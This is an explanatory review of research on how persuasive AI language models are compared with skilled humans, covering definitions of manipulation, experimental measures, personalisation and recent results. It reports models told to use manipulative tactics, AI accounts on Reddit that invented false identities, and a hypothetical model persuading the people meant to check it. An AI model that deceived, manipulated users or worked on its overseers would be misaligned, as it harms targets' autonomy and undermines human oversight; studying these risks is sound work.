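# How AI Persuasion and Manipulation Compare with Human Ability, and What Changes When a Model Can See a Target's Online Profile

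## What counts as persuasion and manipulation, and how they are measured

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt it in typed conversation. Over the past few years, researchers have compared how well models and people persuade. The people were at first mostly ordinary users of online survey sites, and more recently champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In related experiments, researchers give the model facts about its target, the person it is trying to persuade. These may come from a questionnaire or from the target's online profile, meaning whatever others can find or infer from public posts, accounts and web pages. Personalisation means fitting a message to such facts.

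A chatbot might persuade a smoker to quit by citing accurate statistics, or persuade a pensioner to empty a savings account by frightening them. Most experiments would record both simply as a change in belief or behaviour. Distinguishing between them requires definitions that philosophers have argued over for decades.

### Honest argument and manipulation

The AI company Google DeepMind has published the most detailed working definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets them out, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies them in an experiment. Persuasion is the umbrella term, which includes rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the target relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, is open about its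 aim, and leaves the target free to weigh the case and reject it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misstating the facts. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief.

Suppose someone wants a colleague to take the train to a conference instead of driving. They might write, "The train takes two hours ten, about fifty minutes less than driving, and you said you still had slides to finish. You do have to change once." Or they might write, "Everyone on the team thinks driving is selfish. There are only two seats left at this price, and people die on that road all the time." The first message gives reasons the colleague can check and admits a drawback. The second is manipulative because it works through shame, hurry and fear. If the writer made up the claim about the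 seats, it is also deceptive. But manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. Even if the team really does disapprove of driving, the writer is using that disapproval to pressure the colleague.

The message about journey times is also personalised, since it draws on what the colleague said about the slides. El-Sayed and colleagues see little wrong with personalisation in itself, and rank it as the least risky of the six persuasive mechanisms they describe. In their example, someone recommending a train stresses its speed to a traveller in a hurry and its small carbon footprint to one who worries about the climate. But they caution that the same knowledge makes manipulation more effective, because a persuader who knows that a target is anxious also knows that fear will work.

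Coercion and nudging fall outside manipulation in this scheme. "Drive, and I'll cancel your travel budget" is coercion because it forcibly restricts the target's options. A booking form with the train already selected is a nudge, which changes how the options are presented without arguing for any of them. The boundaries are not strict, since El-Sayed and colleagues themselves include default settings and some kinds of threat in their map of persuasive mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that they may be less willing to have it if they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and philosophers have reached no consensus on whether the surgeon is manipulating the patients.

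Theories of manipulation disagree about what all cases have in common. Some define it as influence that bypasses or damages reasoning, often by staying hidden. Others define it as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives everyday counterexamples to each. Nagging and peer pressure are rarely hidden and need no trick, while pure misdirection applies no pressure. DeepMind's wording fits the theories about damaged reasoning. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes a division common in medical ethics that treats everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, which would include most nudges. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) ties manipulation to deceiving people, which would exclude the shaming message if the team really does disapprove. A figure for how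 often a model manipulates therefore means little without knowing which definition the researchers used.

For their experiment Akbulut and colleagues narrowed the idea to eight tactics that a reader can look for in a transcript:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones
- othering and maligning, meaning that the speaker blames or blackens some outside group
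- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the target
- sowing doubt about the target's own memory or judgement
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Real conversations mix these tactics with honest argument. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client starts running, nobody can tell whether the health benefits or the shaming persuaded them. The same problem affects every experiment in which a model uses facts and manipulative tactics together.

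Both DeepMind papers also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm even when it fails, because it does not respect the target's capacity to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the target changes course and the change is bad for them. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, someone may follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

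### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on persuasive strength comes from one basic design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a careful version of it. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and other institutions, first asked each target to rate their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the target a partner, which was either a language model arguing for the statement, a human arguing for it, or, for the control group, a model chatting about something non-political. Target and partner exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns, and the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the targets whether their partner was a person. Afterwards the targets rated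 the statement again, and the researchers compared the groups.

The control group is needed because people's answers can change even without persuasion. They may reconsider, or place the slider slightly differently the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, stubbornness and traits nobody measured, so any difference at the end must come from the conversations or from chance.

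| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Effect beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 41 | 1 | – |
| Talked with a human | 40 | 49 | 9 | 8 |
| Talked with a model | 40 | 54 | 14 | 13 |

The human persuaders have an effect of 8 points and the model has an effect of 13, so the model's advantage is 5 points. Published estimates are based on the same subtraction, but they use statistical models that also adjust for each target's starting rating, the issue and the individual persuader.

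An effect of 13 points is an average, so it could mean that every target moved 13 points, or that a quarter of them moved 52 and the rest didn't move. Those are very different results for an election or a fraud. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. The ratings are also self-reported, so some targets may move the slider out of politeness or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see. A control chat on another subject would not detect that.

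The size of a measured effect depends on what the control group saw. Hackenburg and colleagues used a control chat that argued for nothing, so their effects include everything the persuader achieved. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues read cards that already argued for one side, so their figures show only what a conversation with the model added to, or took away from, the effect of reading. Effects from the two designs therefore can't be compared directly. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment, the cards alone moved people more than in the experiments on finance and public policy, which the team gives as one possible reason why the model looked weakest on health.

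### Points, percentages and odds

In the invented example, the model beats the humans by 5 percentage points, or five steps on a 100-point rating scale. Its effect is also 63% larger than theirs (13 points versus 8), and a headline writer can pick either number. Neither means that 5% or 63% of people changed sides. A percentage point can also measure different things in different studies. When Hackenburg and colleagues let targets give away part of a £1 bonus, one percentage point was one penny.

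Studies with yes-or-no outcomes often report odds ratios instead. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Akbulut and colleagues had targets divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund. They counted targets as having strengthened an existing preference if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the fund they already favoured. Among targets whose model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 316 did so and 328 did not, for odds of 0.96. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of 4.76.

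The outcome was about 2.9 times as common with the model (49% against 17%), not nearly five times, as the odds ratio might suggest. Odds ratios are much larger than ratios of shares when an outcome is common, but close to them when it is rare. In the same team's policy experiment, 14.7% of those who talked with the manipulative model agreed to donate, against 12.1% of the card readers, which gives an odds ratio of 1.25 and a ratio of shares of 1.22. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.99 to 1.58. Since it includes 1, the experiment doesn't rule out that the model made no difference to donations.

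Turning a slider rating into a yes or no also loses information. The DeepMind team counted a belief as flipped when the target crossed the midpoint of 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 did not.

### Judges, donations and simulated people

Live experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have several substitutes. The cheapest is to ask human raters or a language model which of two texts is more persuasive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports that one such model agreed with human verdicts on pairs of arguments 77% of the time. That is respectable agreement about which text looks more convincing, but it doesn't show whether either text changes anyone's mind. A text can also impress a rater who already agrees with it.

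Another shortcut is to estimate attitude change from what the target writes during the conversation. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) suggests that this is a poor substitute for asking the target. It compares scores based on the text with the change people reported. Scores from a language model acting as judge tracked the reported change only modestly, and scores from embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, did not track it significantly.

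Behaviour looks like a harder test, because signing or donating takes effort or money. Researchers count signatures on petitions, money given away or, in studies of fraudulent email, clicks on a harmless link. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that moved people to act. In one of its studies, how much targets felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) but showed no clear link with behaviour (−0.16). A large shift on an attitude slider is therefore weak grounds for predicting donations. Behavioural measures also have limits. The sums are tiny, usually part of a small bonus. For ethical reasons, Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and food supplements that their targets thought they were spending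 money on. And a person may click on a link out of curiosity but be unwilling to hand over a password.

In the remaining approach, one language model tries to persuade another that plays the target, so researchers can test fraud and disinformation without exposing people to them. In a game from OpenAI called MakeMeSay, the model has to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner noticing. In MakeMePay, it plays a con artist asking for money. However, there is direct evidence that simulated people don't behave like real ones. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones.

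Automated tests also disagree about which models are most persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine such tests, most of them with simulated targets, on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25. With only fifteen models that estimate is rough, but even the top of its plausible range (0 to 0.5) is below the 0.7 or so that researchers look for between two measures of one ability. The agreement came largely from the small, weak models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which are the ones regulators worry about, the average correlation was 0.00, so a single automated test is not enough to call one of them "the most persuasive".

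### The human baseline

"Better than humans" means better than a particular group of people, called the human baseline, working under particular conditions. In the invented example, the humans moved their targets from 40 to 49. If more persuasive people had moved them to 53, the model's advantage would have been 1 point instead of 5, even though the model's own result was the same.

Published studies compare models with very different groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues hired ordinary survey-site users as persuaders, paid them £12 an hour with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and gave them no time to prepare. The debaters in the same project had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, chose the issues themselves by vote, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The fundraisers earned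 £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers. A model that beats the survey-site users shows that it is more persuasive than an unprepared stranger with little at stake. Models in this project beat the debaters and fundraisers, which is a much stronger result.

The medium also matters, because these contests took place in typed text between strangers. The platform blocked copying and pasting for everyone so that no human could use AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the target had replied. These rules keep the comparison controlled, but they also prevent human persuaders from using prepared answers, and fundraisers can't use their voice or eye contact in a text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested, and that a friend or family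 doctor has a standing with the target that a stranger lacks.

The audience's beliefs about the speaker can also affect how persuasive a message is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that models often matched people and sometimes beat them, including people offered a cash bonus for persuading. It also reports that humans sometimes did better because audiences distrusted AI-written messages or because of how the messages were labelled. An experiment that hides whether the speaker is an AI removes that disadvantage. This makes it more realistic as a test of scams, where the scammer would also hide this, and less realistic as a test of openly labelled campaign chatbots.

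### How well it works and how often it happens

Whether people change their minds or hand over money are both measures of efficacy, which is how often, or how far, an attempt at influence succeeds. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A model can be high on either and low on the other. For example, a model that lies in every reply but convinces nobody has high propensity and low efficacy. Propensity corresponds to process harm, because the attempt itself wrongs the target, and efficacy corresponds to outcome harm, because a successful attempt can lead to a bad outcome.

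Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity as the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of the eight tactics, under two sets of instructions. Both sets gave the model a hidden goal. One also told it to use the tactics, while the other told it not to invent facts or deceive. To measure efficacy, they compared targets' beliefs and actions with those of the card readers. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" because the honest arguments in the same chat may have persuaded the target. How often the model used the tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded.

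To count tactics, the team used a language model to recognise them. The model was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against ordinary human raters fell to 57% on a set made up largely of borderline cases. The team points out that experts agreed with the model more than with the lay raters, but both agreement scores were close to chance, at 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with the lay raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A safer reading is that there is no agreement yet on where manipulation begins in the hard cases, and that the philosophical dispute over definitions shows up in the measurements as error.

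Matters of opinion raise a separate difficulty because they have no correct answer for a model to lead people away from. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes measuring instead whether the model tries to persuade at all when a topic comes up, whether it will argue for either side, and how likely it is to argue against the view it otherwise gives as its own. Since a few exchanges seldom shift a strong conviction, the paper also suggests studies that follow people over many conversations.

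A model may be able to manipulate people but refuse when asked to, and most automated tests don't account for this. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked last in the codeword game because it declined every round. Yet it was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument. In another test, the models had to argue for false statements, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the statement in 64% of its answers. When the researchers scored only the answers that defended the falsehood, Sol convinced the simulated target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A very persuasive model may therefore score low on a manipulation test because its safeguards work, and anyone who got past them could use its ability to persuade.

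## The main positions and the questions that divide them

Researchers disagree about how much harm that ability will do. Some base their view on the contests that models have won against expert humans. Others look at elections and propaganda campaigns and find little evidence that AI has changed anyone's mind. A third group worries most about models that have information about their target, and the DeepMind teams are more concerned with how models persuade than with how strongly.

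### Influence will follow the best models

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuaders often compete for the same person, as when two campaigns want the same undecided voter or two charities the same donor. The side that persuades slightly better gets the vote or the money. Until now, the result has depended partly on who had the more talented and motivated advocates. In their experiments, models moved targets roughly five points further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A campaign with such a model might therefore beat a rival with a stronger case and better speakers.

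Those who already have money are the most likely to benefit. Companies, parties and governments spend heavily on influencing people, and a model this good could replace the professionals in their text campaigns rather than just assist them. But Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how power could pass to the companies that build the models. If both sides in a referendum rent the same system, they have equal access to it, but the supplier still decides which positions the model will argue for. A model that argues for one side and refuses to argue for the other gives that side an advantage in the vote. The researchers even consider a case with no human client, in which a model with its own aims persuades the people whose job is to check it.

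Clark (2026) responds to these results in *Import AI 462* by saying that society has to choose what to do with the technology, because "not voting is voting". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the technology's suppliers.

Whether influence becomes more concentrated depends on how scarce good persuaders remain. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that cheap AI advocacy could instead help small charities and grassroots activists against richer rivals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave one small, freely available model extra training and made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. If almost anyone can have a strong persuader, rival campaigns may cancel each other out. But scammers face no rival in the conversation, and if they run the model on their own computers, no supplier can refuse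 to serve them.

### Strong in experiments, weak in the world

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and anything clearly beyond them. The professionals include salespeople, marketers and diplomats. Linch suggests Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and Bill Clinton at talking politics in person, as examples of the best humans. Linch places current models somewhere between the median person and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty.

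Linch is rating something much broader than Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so their claims don't directly contradict each other. Linch's essay covers any attempt to shift people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies or religions. A quarter of an hour of typed argument about British policy tests only a small part of this, so a model could beat every debater at it and still be worse than an ordinary car dealer at selling cars.

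Linch accepts that models won the experiments but calls the set-ups contrived, and doubts that we can learn much about real donations from people giving away part of a £1 bonus. The essay also suggests that experiments may understate the danger, because ethics rules stop most researchers from letting a model lie freely, and real manipulators have no such rules. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, the accounts invented backstories, including one of being a rape victim. They did better against real users than the same model had done in OpenAI's in-house ratings.

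Linch is swayed most by a "gestalt impression" that AI persuasion seems to have had far less impact and reach in the world than professional-level skill would suggest, and gives this more weight than the experiments. It is hard to know how far to trust this impression, because people can only form it from the attempts they notice, and they are least likely to notice covert persuasion when it works.

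Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for measurable effects. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and 1.7% of the voters replied. Of those, 10–20% kept talking for an hour or more, or two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli thinks foreign propagandists have done no better. OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models described five influence operations, none of which reached a real audience.

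The advertising figures are the weakest part of this case. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement also can't hold a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 experiments to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The first OpenAI report, from 2024, predates most of the models that beat the experts. The chatbot figures are much more relevant, because they show that almost nobody wanted to have the kind of conversation that persuades people in experiments.

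Tadepalli attributes the gap between experiments and the real world to experiments being "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, whereas a human canvasser first has to get people to listen. People who sign up to discuss an issue with a stranger also probably don't hold very strong views on it. Tadepalli thinks the gap matters beyond persuasion, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-grade skills where we can compare test results with real-world outcomes. If progress in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world here, it may not in other such areas, including AI research.

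Simon, too, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these obstacles to limit good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories, as much as bad ones. They also limit how much money a campaign can save by using language models. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, such a campaign would pay $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving of about a quarter to a half.

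Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. But they note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform. The missing effects are therefore better evidence about campaigns and propagandists, who have to find an audience, than about companies that already have one.

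### A model that knows its target

A con artist could always study a victim before making contact, but this took time, so most fraudulent email went out in identical copies. Spear phishing, in which the fraudster writes for one particular recipient, was worth the effort only for valuable targets. A model that can read someone's online profile and draft the message removes most of that work. People who study phishing consider language models dangerous for this reason, even if each message is no better than a skilled fraudster's.

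Others think personalisation makes the persuasion itself stronger. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues set GPT-4 against humans in one-to-one debates. It did about as well as a human when it had no information about its opponent, and better when it had basic demographic facts. In press coverage quoted on Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, Salvi compares this to having "a very smart friend who really knows how to push your buttons". Akbulut and colleagues cite similar findings by Matz and colleagues (2024), whose AI-written messages worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile.

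Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that persuasion has plenty of room to improve, because many techniques work only after a lot of trial and error on a particular kind of target. No human has enough time or data for that, but an AI system with records of millions of conversations with similar people might. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a model can adjust its approach during a conversation as it learns how the target responds, and can influence them over a long relationship in steps too small to notice. If these arguments are right, experiments that give a model a few facts about a stranger understate what personalisation can do.

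The main reply comes from 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Giving the model personal information added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no form of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. They conclude that the models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and that the fear of personalised political messages is exaggerated. Simon interprets the evidence the same way, and traces the fear to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political advertising.

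Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they mean different things by personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models participants' survey answers, which covered their opinion on the issue, their reasons for it and, in some versions, facts such as age and party, but nothing from an online profile. The models without this information also talked with participants and could respond to whatever they said. The 0.43 points therefore measure what survey answers add to a political discussion that is already under way. A fraudster needs the recipient to open a message and believe that it comes from a colleague, and personal details could be very useful for that even if they hardly improve an argument.

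### The means matter more than the strength

People often want to be persuaded, and they pay for coaching, weight-loss programmes and courses that will get them to do what they already think they should. A test that measures only how much a model changes behaviour can't distinguish this help from manipulation, so El-Sayed et al. and Akbulut et al. want to measure manipulation separately.

They also have practical reasons. Before releasing a model, a company can read the model's output but can't observe how it will affect millions of users, and researchers aren't allowed to seriously harm people to find out. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues think developers should look for problems before harm reaches that threshold, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large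 one for society. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for precaution because no human reviews most conversations between people and chatbots.

The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is a poor guide to how much damage it will do, since it did not reliably predict success in Akbulut and colleagues' own experiments.

The information account creates another problem, because a model that appears to persuade rationally with facts may be making false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and targets mostly couldn't tell them apart. DeepMind's definition of manipulation includes misstating the facts, so some of what looks like honest argument may count as manipulation. Even true claims might overwhelm someone's judgement if the model makes them faster than anyone could check them.

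Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds it encouraging that evidence persuades best. Stafford describes the pessimistic alternative as an arms race in which each side looks for convenient facts, makes them up if it can't find any, and finally tries to control the institutions that produce facts so that models will repeat the ones it prefers. Stafford admits that some of this already happens, but argues that it has not made facts worthless and probably won't.

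### Where the disagreements lie

Many of these positions are compatible. A model could win nearly every typed argument and still struggle to get strangers to start one. Personal details could make a fraudulent email much more persuasive but add little to a political argument. Whether a model persuades by fair means is a separate question. The positions conflict on a smaller number of questions that experiments can help answer.

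- Are the human baselines fair? When Hackenburg and colleagues held their models to human speed and message length, coached debaters drew level. That is the right contest for deciding who argues better, but a campaign has no reason to slow its model down.
- What causes the advantage? If it is the number of claims, models should lose much of their lead where messages have to be short, and checking facts becomes an obvious defence. Neither follows if they win through warmth or by reading the target well.
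- Does personal information add to it? The answer may differ for opinions, purchases and clicks on a fraudulent link, and a few survey answers are a poor substitute for years of someone's posts.
- Do manipulative tactics work better than honest argument? If they do, experiments with well-behaved models underestimate what a criminal could achieve, as Linch suspects. If they don't, developers can train models not to manipulate without making them much worse at legitimate persuasion.
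- Do the effects last, and do they reach people who haven't agreed to take part in a study? Five to ten months after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the models' effect had disappeared. A single chat may therefore matter little, but people go back to the same chatbot again and again, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations add up.

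## Whether models out-persuade skilled people

In most studies until 2026, models and people were about equally persuasive. Few of the people were professional persuaders, and AI companies have since replaced nearly all the models, so those results are now mainly of historical interest. They help explain why researchers later recruited human persuaders so carefully.

### Early comparisons, 2023 to 2025

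Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, an early study from April 2024, compared arguments by survey participants with arguments by several Claude models for the same claims. The participants wrote about 250 words per argument on subjects where few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and the most persuasive author won a bonus. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated it again. The human arguments shifted readers most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive model, was small enough that it could be due to chance.

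Anthropic averaged the models' results over four sets of instructions, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources. Arguments written under that set were the most persuasive overall, so the average probably understates what a model could do with the best instructions. The human result may also understate human ability, since the writers were not experts in persuasion.

OpenAI compared its models with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its *o1 system card* (2024) and *o3 mini system card*, published eight weeks later, describe the same test. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive replies from users, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked human evaluators to grade the replies from 1 to 5. Based on 3,000 grades, it placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles of humans. This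 means that a randomly chosen reply from one of these models had an 80–90% chance of getting a better grade than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI reserved the term "clear superhuman performance" for models above the 95th percentile.

OpenAI's evaluators hadn't posted the opinion themselves, and nobody checked whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Linch notes that GPT-4o reached about the 98th percentile in the covert Zurich experiment on the same forum, compared with about the 78th in OpenAI's grading. But the Zurich accounts also used false identities, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the difference in audience.

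*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants. The consultants and GPT-4 each wrote short messages for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part. On average, GPT-4's ordinary messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and 2.4 points when arguing against them.

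All eight consultants were Democrats, though, and GPT-4 was significantly better only at right-leaning messages. It did better at arguing against vaccine mandates, for instance, but tied with the consultants at arguing for them. The researchers found no obvious sign that the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages, which were about as long as the others. The consultants may just have been worse at defending views they reject. Consultants also usually work with colleagues over several weeks, and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. Still, the experiment shows that by late 2023 GPT-4 could match Democratic consultants at making Democratic arguments. Readers also had trouble telling the two apart, and a quarter of those who saw only human messages thought an AI had written them.

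Experienced debaters did about as well against a model as the consultants did. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged an anonymised version. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Raters gave it higher marks than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but similar marks for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

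*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically nothing. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average combines some studies in which models did better with others in which they did worse.

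Hölbling and colleagues examined why models out-persuaded people in some results but not others. Models seemed to do much better in conversation than in single messages, once the researchers adjusted for the subject and the model. However, in the same analysis, GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than the much more capable GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Twelve results are probably too few to separate the effects of model, subject and format, as the researchers warn. Seven of the 12 came from single messages and five from the GPT-3 family. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the finding of no difference between models and people doesn't conflict with later results in which newer models out-persuaded people in conversation.

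### Paying people to persuade

In one of those seven studies, the model clearly out-persuaded people who had money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and the rest discussed each question in a live chat with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money when a quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for.

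Quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 points (confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was small when it argued for the correct answer (88.6% against 85.1%), where there was little room to do better, and larger when it argued for a wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). Accuracy was 70% for people who took the quiz alone, 62% when a human tried to mislead the quiz taker, and 55% when Claude did.

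The human persuaders were paid, which gave them a reason to try but didn't make them skilled. They were ordinary survey-site users and typed an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70. The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, quiz takers went along with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the human persuaders on the same kinds of question. Chance could explain that difference, although DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, so quiz takers weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

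Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point with each question after that, while the human persuaders did equally well throughout. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers learned to discount what Claude told them. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People have more chances to notice that a persuader is wrong in a quiz, where they already know some of the answers, than in a conversation about government policy.

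### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and much better human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. The 295 human persuaders competed against Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy. Each attitude score was the average of three ratings.

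The researchers first published their results in June 2026. In November they revised the figures and narrowed the title, which now specifies "text-based dialogue". In the revised version, models beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Models' advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Survey-site users with no preparation | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Survey-site users who won through a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
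| Elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition, with three weeks' notice | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers from a British firm, with a week's notice | 5.9 |

These gaps are large relative to the humans' own effects. Canvassers moved targets 6.9 points further than the control conversations did, and the models moved them nearly twice as far. Among targets who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

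The debaters trailed the models by 6.0 points, instead of 4.6, when Hackenburg and colleagues compared them only with the models in the same experiment. The models' results are averages over several systems, so someone who picked the best one could expect to do better than the average. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive.

Both sides had an incentive or an instruction to do well, but they got different help. The researchers told every model to rely on information, because their earlier experiments had found that this worked best. The human persuaders prepared a lot but got little feedback. Before their first contest, the debaters each held about five practice conversations with real targets, without learning how persuasive they had been. The tournament winners found out only whether they had reached the next round. The debaters still lost after later coaching that included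 feedback, so the lack of it was not their only disadvantage.

Surprisingly, the experienced canvassers did about as well as survey-site users who had won an online tournament. Their skill may depend on seeing and hearing the other person, or they may be good at raising money without being especially good at arguing about government policy. In either case, beating them at typed policy arguments is weaker evidence about professional persuaders than their experience would suggest. The debaters are the better test because they train to argue about policy.

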